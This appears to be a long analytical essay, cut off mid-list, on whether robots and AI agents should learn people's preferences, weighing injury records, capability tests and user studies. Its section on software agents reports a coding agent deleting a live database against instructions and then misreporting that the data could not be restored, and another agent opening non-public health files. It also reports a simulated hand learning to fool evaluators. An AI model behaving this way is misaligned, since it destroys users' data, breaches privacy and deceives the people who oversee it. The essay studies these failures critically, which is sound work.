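Defenders of preference learning have a good reply to much of this, which is that a robot has to learn norms from people too. Much of what good conduct on a ward requires is hard to notice until something disrupts it. In 2023 a Finnish hospital tested Välkky, a humanoid robot that nurses controlled remotely. Nettleton and co-authors (2024) describe how the initial excitement gave way to learning, adaptation and redesign on the ward. *Striving for Presence on a Hospital Ward* (2026) analyses the same trial and argues that its difficulties exposed parts of nursing that usually stay tacit. Its data came from nurses, managers, roboticists and only one patient, so it provides little evidence about the norms that patients would choose.

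Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people's choices are useful evidence about norms. They observe that people who rate AI systems usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. Designers can therefore keep the comparison formula and change only the question. With scores of 9 and 6 and β = 1, the night nurse would pick the fast schedule 95% of the time if asked which she preferred, but she might well pick the quiet one if asked how a robot ought to behave on a ward at night.

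A nurse's own preferences might also change if she thought about them for longer. A reader commenting on the Duck of Minerva post argues that real people's preferences include the well-being of others, so a machine that ignored everyone else would not satisfy even its own user. A nurse who takes her patients' sleep into account may score the schedules 6 and 8 instead of 9 and 6. Such concern for others narrows the disagreement considerably in a hospital, but less so in a warehouse, where an employer may care about the workers and still set the target too high.

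Existing norms can also be bad. A ward might wake its patients at six because that suits the shift change, and all the staff might consider it normal. A robot that learned the ward's customs would help preserve the practice, while a robot that learned from the patients might reveal how much they dislike it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. They also warn that if most of the people who judge a machine overlook some form of discrimination, the machine will learn to overlook it too, much as language models pick up prejudice from what people write.

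The two sides still disagree about what should happen when people cannot agree on a norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the rules that people would accept if they could negotiate. But to predict those rules, a machine has to estimate what each person wants and how strongly, so it still has to learn preferences. They argue more convincingly that people can agree on a few rules more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. People on a ward could probably agree to keep robots away from the beds at night without settling whether robots belong in aged care.

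They also accept that people can decide for themselves where a machine hardly affects anyone else. Somebody who lives alone can have her robot vacuum at midnight if the walls are thick enough. A hospital patient who can't sleep may want the robot to bring her tea at three in the morning, but somebody is asleep in the next bed, so the ward has to decide whether her preference is reason enough to bring it.

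## Does harm come from wrong objectives or from poor execution?

A robot can be right to bring a patient tea at three in the morning and still spill it on her. Most of the disagreements so far have been about what a machine should aim for, but machines also do harm when a part breaks or a gripper slips. If falls, bad sensing and failed grasps cause most of the harm, learning people's preferences is not the first remedy. The tea delivery could go wrong in four ways.

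| Cause | What happens to the tea | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or sensing fault | A wrist motor fails, or the camera misses the edge of the table | Better parts and inspection |
| Failure to carry out a sound objective | The robot works properly and aims to keep the cup level, but spills it | More training or practice |
| Wrong or incomplete objective | The robot delivers the tea perfectly and wakes the patient in the next bed | A better objective, perhaps a learned one |
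| Human error or misuse | A nurse sends the robot to the wrong bed | Training, or a design that prevents the mistake |

An objective is at fault if the harm would still happen when every part works, nobody makes a mistake, and the robot does exactly what the objective calls for. The theory of omitted requirements implies that this should happen often once machines optimise well. Accident records offer a partial check on that prediction.

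### Injuries and deaths at work

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and found 41 deaths over 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it hit the worker. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance, often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. One worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again.

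Most of these deaths seem to belong under human error, although that label can be unfair to a worker whose employer wants the line restarted quickly. A defender of preference learning might count some of them as wrong objectives, since the arm followed a program that didn't account for a person in the way. But a reward model would have added very little, because everyone already knew that the worker didn't want to be crushed. The robot needed a way to detect her, or somebody needed to switch it off.

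Less serious injuries are much more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims at the state's public insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Contact with objects and equipment caused 57.9% of them, overexertion 20.6%, and falls, slips and trips 10.6%. About 85% of the claims involved only medical care or no more than a week off work. In 202 claims the robot had no power at the time, so it can't have been pursuing any objective.

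Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot-related accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to the US workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mainly caused fractures to the legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards, and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

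Safety engineers can fairly cite all three studies. The number of claims in Ohio also fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped. But they couldn't calculate injury rates because they had no reliable count of employees at every company.

The records are much weaker evidence about objectives. Layne notes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which repeat a fixed program and have no learned objective. In Ohio, only 64 claims involved mobile robots, and 12 came from health care and social assistance. Workers' compensation doesn't cover residents, patients or visitors.

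The Ohio claims also describe each incident in only one to three sentences. In 55% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they could not tell whether it had power. Descriptions this limited are unlikely to show what a robot was optimising. In one case, an employee reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel moved and ran over his hand. He may have made a mistake, the designer may have put the switch in a bad place, or a sensor may have failed. The researchers coded the vehicle as mobile, autonomous, uncaged and powered, but those codes don't show which explanation is right.

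Some of the 222 overexertion claims may stem from wrong objectives. Suresh and colleagues include workers who strained themselves through repetitive or forceful movements while loading parts for a robot. If a manager had set the pace too high, the objective was at fault, but the worker would report only a bad back. The same problem affects the Amazon warehouses where minor injuries rose as robots took over the walking and lifting. A picker with a sore wrist might not mention a robot in her claim, because no robot touched her, and a keyword search would then miss the claim.

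A wrong objective may also do harm that doesn't appear in injury records, such as a shredded letter or a night's lost sleep, because nobody files a compensation claim for these.

### Surgical robots

Surgical robots have a larger record of adverse events. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. In 1,557 cases, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in 1,078, an instrument did something unintended, such as moving without the surgeon's command.

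The researchers also read 410 injury reports from 2000 to 2012 and noted the cause that each one gave.

| Reported cause | Injuries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Device malfunction | 254 | 62.0% |
| Mistakes by surgeons or staff, including poor positioning of the patient | 46 | 11.2% |
| Burns near incisions, stray electrical current and shocks | 17 | 4.1% |
| Inherent risks of surgery and the patient's history | 16 | 3.9% |
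| No cause given | 77 | 18.8% |

Reporters attributed half of the 86 deaths reviewed to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes, and gave little or no information about 31%.

Unsurprisingly, no row in the table covers wrong objectives, since the surgeon makes the decisions and these robots translate the surgeon's hand movements into smaller movements of the instruments. The FDA reports therefore don't show whether wrong objectives are rare in autonomous machines. They do suggest that when a person stays in control throughout, the remaining problems are mainly broken equipment. Later reports on robotic hip replacements show a similar pattern. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events between 2017 and 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation.

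The true share of hardware faults is probably lower, because manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, and human errors are less likely to reach the FDA's database. Many malfunctions are missing from it too. Individual hospitals reported malfunctions in an average of 3% of procedures, over six times the rate in the FDA data.

Many events also had more than one cause. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The team was not adequately trained for this, and the surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of switching to a conventional procedure. The operation became very long and the patient was injured. Better parts, better training or a different decision might each have prevented the injury.

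### Chores that robots cannot yet do reliably

Home robots are too new to have an injury record like this, so the best evidence comes from tests of what they can do. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on specific tasks in February 2026, considering only the best robot for each task. Their scale has five levels: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment.

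| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | About 95% accuracy in a one-hour demonstration |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Significant limits | Success only with sockets that are easy to reach |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | No demonstrated use of an unfamiliar lock |
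| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot held planks while a person did the screwing |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Worked in new homes, but often not on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot did the whole job |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | No robot closed the bag |
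| Watering plants | Significant limits | Spills, and water on the leaves |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Separate skills only, with ingredients already cut |

Rivière and Denain identify adapting to new objects and places as the main bottleneck. Warehouse operators can arrange the space around their robots, but a family that buys new saucepans doesn't want to retrain its robot. This suggests that making most home robots more competent is more urgent than refining their objectives.

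Even so, an observer can't always tell incompetence from a wrong objective. When the plant-watering robot poured water on the leaves, it may have aimed for the soil and missed, or its training may never have distinguished soil from leaves, in which case more practice won't help.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has since reported rapid progress. According to Market Business News, the company announced on 17 September 2026 that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in 9% of trials. Both versions had received the same training on these tasks in other places.

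The data come from people who film themselves working. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that processes 30 minutes of uploaded video every second, and says the company has paid contributors $15 million. It also argues that adapting to new places is a data problem.

Figure ran the home trials itself, so the exact numbers need independent confirmation, but the gap between 9% and 56% success is large. The improvement came from observing people, as Russell recommends, but the trials only show that it made the robot more skilled. A robot could pass by making the bed neatly even if the resident hates having her blanket tucked in. At a 56% success rate, a robot that attempts three chores a day still fails more than once a day on average. Figure cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics.

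Other results vary widely with the test. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* set a series of difficult chores, and within months robots had managed tasks such as turning a key. He admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple, camera-guided machines could do. But Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average reliability on those challenge tasks at only about 52%.

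A failed chore, such as a dropped towel, isn't necessarily harmful, but a heavy robot that falls on a child could kill her. Robert Gruendel, who had led product safety at Figure, sued the company for wrongful termination in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports his claim that he had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to the news aggregator AllMind AI, he also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door and that the company weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors.

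Figure denies the claims and says that it dismissed him for poor performance and will contest the suit. No ruling or settlement appears to be public, so these remain allegations. If they are true, the gash points to a hardware or execution fault, and the obvious protection would be to limit contact force. A decision to cut back safety work would be a human failing that information about residents' preferences would not fix.

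### Software agents that exceed their authority

Software agents can't injure people by falling on them, as robots can. They fail in roughly one attempt in three, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but many of those failures just leave the work undone. In three better-known incidents, agents went beyond what people had authorised.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database. Jason Lemkin, the software investor using the agent, said he had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

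Lemkin had stated his preference plainly, so the agent did not lack information about what he wanted. An agent like this has two objectives, the instruction from its user and the score its developers used in training. It may have failed to carry out a sound instruction. If the training rewarded finished code and rarely penalised ignoring a restriction, the training objective was also incomplete, and the agent's behaviour followed from it. Both explanations could be true, and somebody would have to examine how the developers trained and tested the model to find out, because the conversation between Lemkin and the agent would not settle the matter. Separating the databases would help in either case, because an agent can't delete data that it can't reach.

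In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The outcome alone doesn't show why this happened. If the agent's instructions ruled out opening such files, it failed to follow them. If they specified a result without limiting how to get it, they were incomplete. If somebody had left the files exposed, human error also contributed.

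In the third case, OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company doesn't give up a major release lightly, so this is fairly strong evidence that the problem persists in very capable models. OpenAI withheld the model, so the case isn't evidence of harm to the public.

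Three conspicuous cases can't show how often agents cause harm unless we also know how many tasks agents completed without incident. They also only weakly support learning individual preferences, because hardly anyone wants an agent to delete a live database or open confidential health files. A general rule and proper access controls would cover both. Preference learning would be more useful where reasonable users differ, such as over whether an agent may send a routine email without asking.

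### What changes as machines improve

A robot has to be fairly competent before it can do the wrong task well. Suppose that 5% of the chores a robot completes upset somebody because its objective left something out. That figure is invented, but it shows how the balance of causes could shift. Per 1,000 chores attempted:

| Chores completed | Execution failures | Completed chores that upset somebody | Share of problems due to the objective |
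|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 910 | 4.5 | 0.5% |
| 56% | 440 | 28 | 6% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 99% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |

The first two rows use Figure's completion rates. If a robot completes a share c of its chores and a share w of those upset somebody, wrong objectives account for cw / (1 − c + cw) of the problems. With w at 5%, wrong objectives cause more problems than execution failures once the robot completes just over 95% of its chores. Problems from wrong objectives also become more frequent as the robot completes more chores, even though the objective is no worse.

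The table counts problems but doesn't measure how serious they are. In Ohio, six claims for permanent total disability made up almost half of the total cost of 1,076 claims. If one in a thousand execution failures is a humanoid robot falling on someone, poor execution could still cause more harm than wrong objectives long after it has become the less common problem.

The 5% is also unlikely to stay the same. Videos of people tidying show what they leave alone, so the data that make a robot more skilful may also improve its judgment. If w fell to 1% by the time the robot completed 99% of its chores, 1,000 attempts would produce 9.9 objective problems and 10 execution failures. But owners will give a capable robot harder jobs and watch it less closely, which could push w back up.

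The available evidence is consistent with a shift from poor execution to wrong objectives as machines become more competent, but it doesn't prove one. Home robots still fail mostly at execution. Warehouse robots handle items reliably, and the remaining complaints are often about the pace managers set for the people working beside them. The worst software incidents involve agents competent enough to do damage. A company about to put a humanoid robot into homes should therefore improve the robot's balance and force limits before its reward model. The order is less obvious for a software agent that already has access to a company's files.

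### Reports that could settle the question

Existing reporting systems could answer this question with some changes. US injury statistics had no separate code for robots in the years Layne studied, which is why he had to search for keywords, though he reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering adding one. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, and Sanders and co-authors want more structured and detailed descriptions. For machines that learn, a useful report would also include:

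1. the instruction the machine received, the version of its policy, and what its developers had trained it to achieve;
2. what its sensors registered, what movement or action the policy chose, and what the machine then did;
3. which limits and permissions were in force;
4. what the people affected had wanted, including bystanders;
5. how many hours or tasks similar machines had completed without an incident.

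The second item would help distinguish a sensing fault from a bad decision, for example by showing whether the plant-watering robot aimed at the leaves. The last item would let researchers calculate rates, which they couldn't do in any of the workplace studies.

In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, researchers in South Korea trace the direct and root causes of 369 robot accidents between 2009 and 2019, using details such as the work procedure and the type of accident. Washington State investigates individual cases involving newer kinds of robots. The CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* lists remedies such as proximity warnings and a second person to watch the machine.

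The Ohio study offers a method for classifying the causes of harm consistently. Three reviewers independently rated each of 2,399 possible cases on a five-point scale for how likely it was that a robot was involved, then discussed the uncertain ones. Reviewers could rate causes the same way. They would first ask whether the harm would have happened even if the machine had done exactly what its objective called for. If so, they would ask whether almost anyone would have objected, or only the people in that home or on that ward.

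A robot that crushes a hand while following its program perfectly has an incomplete objective, but a written limit is a better remedy than learning preferences, because almost anyone would object to the injury. The case for learning preferences is stronger when a robot throws away a letter its owner wanted to keep. To find such cases, investigators would need reports of complaints and near misses as well as injuries, preferably from robots that already complete more than 95% of their chores. If most complaints depended on who lived in the house, general rules would not be enough.

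## Does preference learning work with ordinary users?

A robot can learn a household's wishes only if the people who live there can teach it in the time they are willing to give. Researchers have tested many of the methods described so far only on simulated users, which are programs that choose according to a fixed, known objective with some random error. Real people can get bored, and researchers don't always know what they want. Studies with real people are smaller, with more modest results.

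*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) reports that people without expertise trained robots for household chores and grocery checkout within a few minutes. They improved the robot's movements a little at a time, so they didn't have to demonstrate a perfect movement.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

Someone who worries about coffee near her laptop probably doesn't mind an empty cup there. A robot with one fixed penalty for time above the laptop will either make a pointless detour with the empty cup or risk a spill with the full one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, separate the question of when something matters from the question of how much the person cares about it:

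1. The robot shows her two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. She can also answer that they are equal.
2. A neural network learns from her answers how to adjust the feature. One second above the laptop might count in full when the cup is full and hardly at all when it is empty.
3. She then answers ordinary comparisons, from which the robot learns how to weigh the adjusted features against each other.

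With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many comparisons in the third step as methods that learn the effect of the situation indirectly. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. But both the new and the indirect methods had already received 100 answers, or 300 when all three features depended on the situation. If an indirect method then needs 100 comparisons and the new one needs 10, the totals, including the first 100 answers, are 200 and 110. The saving grows if the robot reuses the adjusted features for other tasks, as the researchers intend.

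Twelve people then tried the questions in person, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. After 50 practice questions, each person answered 100 questions about how far a robot carrying a utensil should stay from a person, and 100 about how far it should stay from a stove. On a screen, they then inspected an untrained version of the program and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers, without knowing which was which. They rated every trained version above the untrained one. Ratings were higher with 50 answers than with 25, but levelled off after that.

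So people can answer such questions and recognise their own preferences in the result. The study can't confirm the tenfold saving, because the researchers didn't test the older methods on real people's answers. Another limitation is that participants judged a display of what the program had learned and never lived with a robot that acted on it.

The most useful finding may be how much the participants differed. Six of the 12 had broadly the same preference about distance from a person, while the other six had five variations on it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each had their own variation. A default based on the most common answer would have matched just over half of these preferences, though it might have been close enough for some of the others.

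### Learning from someone who is busy

A nurse in the middle of a shift won't answer 100 questions about utensils, so Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, tried to learn from the work people do anyway. In their Yale laboratory, a robot arm passed ingredients to a person who assembled a pizza. The person might want to add the cheese before the sauce, or to have only one container on the table at a time. They could press one of two buttons to tell the robot whether its last action was acceptable.

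The program also treats the person's own actions as evidence. If she adds cheese when she could have added sauce, it becomes more likely that she wants cheese first, and the robot should bring the cheese earlier next time. This helps because pressing the button to reject an action reveals little. It implies only that some other action would have been better, whereas approval identifies the best available action.

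In the table, "Error" measures how far the estimated preferences were from the true ones. The last column gives the share of the robot's actions that would have been wrong if it had followed the estimate.

| What the program learned from | Error, simulated people | Error, real people | Wrong actions, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 46.6% |
| The person's own actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33.3% |
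| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36.4% |

The two error columns aren't directly comparable, because simulated people made ten pizzas and gave feedback on every robot action, while the 21 real participants made three and pressed a button only when they chose to. Combining both kinds of evidence was clearly best with simulated people. With real people, the differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and learning from the person's own actions alone led to slightly fewer wrong actions than the combination.

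Sixteen of the 21 participants were students, and each chose a preference from a list before starting. The program learned from recordings after the sessions, so no participant worked with a robot that had adapted to them. The results give some support for learning by watching what people do, but little for the claim that adding buttons improves on it.

The method also assumes that people want the robot to follow the preferences that guide their own actions. That seems reasonable for a pizza task, but a nurse who hurries past the beds on a ward may want the robot to go slowly, because she can tell who is asleep and the robot may not be able to.

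### People do not always demonstrate what they want

In a 2026 study, Hertel, Nguyen, Cabrera and a colleague at the University of Massachusetts Lowell found a similar gap between what people do and what they want from a robot. People demonstrated short household tasks to a robot arm, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher and closing the door, then chose among different ways for the robot to repeat each movement. Ten people first chose from a limited set. Twenty more used an interface that let them explore the trade-offs, where more of one quality, such as smoothness, meant less of another.

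Participants wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves, according to *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a news release from the journal's publisher, ELSP. This is a problem for methods that learn from demonstrations, because behavioural cloning would reproduce the jerky movement and inverse reinforcement learning might give smoothness little or no weight. But if most people want smoother movement, a manufacturer can make it the default without asking each of them.

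Preferences also varied between people and between tasks. The way someone wanted a dish placed in the dishwasher didn't predict how she wanted the door closed, so a robot might have to learn preferences again for every chore. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) had more success reusing preferences in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*. They learned how people weighed physical and mental effort in a short assembly task, then used those weights to anticipate what the same people would do while building a model aeroplane. Both results could be right, because a dislike of effort may apply to many tasks, while the right amount of smoothness depends on whether the robot is holding a plate.

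People may also misjudge the rules they write themselves. In the user study in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), people set limits on where a robot could move while transporting materials in an industrial facility. A program then offered alternatives that relaxed some of the limits. Nearly all users accepted alternatives, and the robot performed substantially better. Performance improved most for users whose original rules had reduced it most. This is good evidence for having people compare options instead of relying on their rules alone, since they could see how a rule affected performance before deciding whether to keep it. But people who accept an alternative in a study might not be happy with it after working beside the robot for a year.

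In *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (2022), a system based on preferences learned a task faster than the alternative, but users didn't rate the experience any higher. A follow-up study attributed the faster learning to users teaching better with that kind of feedback. The user study in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* found that a robot came closer to the movement people intended when it could use all three kinds of feedback. The researchers noted that the time the robot took to learn from demonstrations may have affected the results.

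Comparing movements on a screen also strains people's memory. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) asked people to rank how a robot arm handed them objects and how a small robot expressed emotions. During a pilot, participants wanted a way to refer back to movements they had already seen.

Exoskeletons avoid this problem because the wearer feels each step. *Visual Preference Inference* (2024) lists exoskeleton walking patterns among the behaviours for which researchers have studied user preferences. A wearer could compare two patterns in a minute of walking, without watching any clips. But a patient relearning to walk gets tired during a session and stronger over a month, so her preference on the first morning may soon be out of date.

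### Accurate predictions and a spoon behind the head

A reward model can predict people's answers well and still train a robot to do the wrong thing. In a well-known early example from 2017, by Christiano and colleagues, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand as it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

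In that case people's answers were wrong because the camera misled them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same kind of failure can occur when every answer is right. In three simulated tasks, a program stood in for users and compared pairs of robot attempts by a known "true" score. A reward model learned from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned score and another on the true one.

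| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned score | Success, true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head because its reward model had learned the wrong rule. In nearly all the attempts that the model learned from, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward moving the spoon backwards, towards the head, instead of penalising distance from the mouth in either direction. A spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth scores −10 under either rule. A spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth should score −20, but under the learned rule it scores +20, which is higher than the score for reaching the mouth.

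In the reaching task, attempts in which the joints moved fast happened to score slightly better in the training data, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In both cases, few of the compared attempts had gone far enough to expose the mistake, but training the policy then pushed the robot into the situations that did. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise.

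*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion and relates it to a case from a video game. A program was supposed to collect a coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program could learn just to run right. The score in that game was correct, so even a perfect reward model wouldn't rule out this sort of mistake.

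Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a lot with the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the model had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position. Larger reward models didn't reliably help either, and penalising the policy for straying from the training data made the results worse.

Missing information was especially damaging. In separate feeding runs, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had information about the food and 4.0% when it didn't. Without it, the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true score succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed it, to learn what good feeding was.

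A sensible remedy is to keep asking questions as the policy changes. If somebody compared a spoon behind the head with a spoon at the mouth, a single answer would contradict the learned rule. Tien and colleagues consider repeated questioning promising but explored it only briefly. Before feeding a real patient, the robot should show its new behaviour in simulation or on a dummy. A fixed limit should also keep the spoon away from the back of the patient's head, whatever the reward model has learned.

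### Corrections about something the robot does not consider

When someone pushes a robot to correct something its model leaves out, the robot can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a woman pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her, and the push also lowers the arm a little. If the robot's model includes height but not distance from people, it will learn to keep the arm lower. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) call this unintended learning in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*.

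To prevent it, they have the robot check whether the push makes sense as a way to change the feature it noticed. A person who wants the arm lower will push mostly downwards. If she pushed hard sideways, she probably wanted something else. The robot estimates

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount, and k is the number of directions in which she could push. A high β means that the push was an efficient way to change that feature.

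In a simplified case with two directions, suppose she pushes the arm 4 units sideways and 1 unit down. Pushing it 1 unit straight down would have lowered it just as much, so β = 2 / (2 × (17 − 1)), or about 0.06. Someone who actually wanted the arm lower might push 3 units down and 0.5 sideways, which gives β = 2 / (2 × (9.25 − 9)) = 4.

The robot converts β into a probability that the correction was about the feature, using pushes recorded from 12 people whose intentions the researchers knew. It then multiplies the usual weight update by roughly that probability. If a push would normally change a weight by 0.3 but has only a 10% chance of being about the feature, the weight changes by about 0.03.

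Bobu and colleagues tested this in person with 12 participants aged 18 to 30, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. The participants corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup, without knowing whether it used the new rule or the older one that learns from every push. In two of the four tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. The new rule kept the robot's movement significantly closer to the desired one in these tasks, and participants reported less need to undo unwanted changes. When the robot had the right feature, the two rules performed equally well.

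This is one of the more convincing user studies in the field, because real people corrected a real robot while it was learning and the comparison was fair. However, participants didn't rate the robot as any better at completing the task. The method stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it to keep its distance, so a user who pushes it away will have to do so again.

To learn from a correction about something it doesn't consider, the robot needs a new feature. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng describe a method in which a person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from right beside her to the other side of the table. The robot first has to detect that a feature is missing, which is difficult because a new user's clumsy push can look just like a precise push about something the robot doesn't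 consider. A flexible model, such as a large neural network, may have more trouble because it can fit almost any single push. Only a varied set of corrections would show that no explanation fits them all. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the approach to demonstrations.

### Wrong assumptions about the person

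Even when a robot has every feature it needs, it usually has to assume how consistently people act on their preferences, and that assumption can be wrong. Candon and colleagues tested the effect of such errors with simulated people. The program's estimates were significantly worse when its assumption was wrong, and the harm was greatest when people were less consistent than it assumed.

Treating people's button presses as less reliable than they are can also make learning worse. In one simulation, people pressed the buttons perfectly but the program treated the presses as almost random. Learning from buttons alone produced an error of 0.44, the worst result of any combination. To avoid such mismatches with real participants, the researchers used each person's practice pizza to estimate how consistent she was. One pizza provides little data, and a person who is careful in a laboratory may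 be much less careful when making dinner at home.

Tien and colleagues also tested errors that aren't random. One simulated user gave more weight to the end of an attempt than to the beginning, and another skipped any comparison in which both attempts were bad. Other simulated users made random errors, including one who reversed 10% of the answers. These errors led to much worse policies, even though the reward models still predicted new answers well. Real users might also skip bad pairs. If two attempts both spill the soup, most people would see little point in saying which was better, but the robot then learns nothing about how to spill less.

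Hertel's participants made a different kind of systematic error by demonstrating jerkier movements than they wanted. More demonstrations wouldn't correct this, because they would be jerky too. The same people's choices between finished movements did reveal what they wanted. Such disagreement between two kinds of feedback is useful information, which a robot would lose by averaging the two.

### What a single session can show

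The laboratory studies support the fairly narrow claim that people can teach a robot simple preferences in a session of about an hour, and that the result often suits them better than no learning. Bobu and colleagues also show that a robot can avoid learning some false lessons. The participants were mostly young, and many were students or had technical training. Few of the results come from people like frail patients or nurses working repeated night shifts, and we can't tell from them whether teaching a robot is still worth the effort after the novelty has worn off.

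Robots have difficulty with new users even in simulation. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which a robot helps simulated people with tasks such as feeding, tooth brushing and washing in bed. The people differ in their disabilities and in how much force, speed and repeated contact they want. Robots coordinated less well with people whose combination of preferences they had not encountered in training. The gap shrank considerably when the training group resembled the new users. A company that trains its robot with its own young employees should therefore not expect the same results in a care home.

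A longer trial also matters because teaching takes time at the start and saves it later. Suppose a resident spends 25 minutes answering 100 questions, and the robot then needs one fewer 20-second correction a day. She would need 75 days to recover her time. A one-hour study would record the time she spent teaching but almost none of the time she saved. It would also miss any time she spent reteaching the robot when her preferences changed, which would reduce the savings.

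### A trial that could settle the matter

A fair trial would run for at least six months and compare preference learning with alternatives a manufacturer could sell. Researchers would randomly assign homes to one of three groups. Every robot would have the same hardware, skills and safety limits.

| Group | How the robot handles matters of taste | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Good default | It follows the choices that suit most households | Start and stop it, and choose the chore |
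| Manual settings | It starts from the same default | Also change settings and give lasting instructions in words |
| Learned policy | It starts from the same default and learns from comparisons, corrections and what residents do | Also answer questions and correct it |

The learned policy has to be compared with a good default, one that moves smoothly and has the common sense of a current general-purpose model, because beating a robot with no training in ordinary manners would prove very little. Comparing it with manual settings matters just as much, because many people who use feeding robots want to make certain choices themselves. If a resident can fix a problem with a one-sentence instruction, the learned policy has to work better than giving that instruction.

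The researchers should measure three main outcomes:

1. **Effort:** the minutes each week that people spend answering questions, changing settings, correcting the robot and redoing its work. Time spent by carers and other family members counts too.
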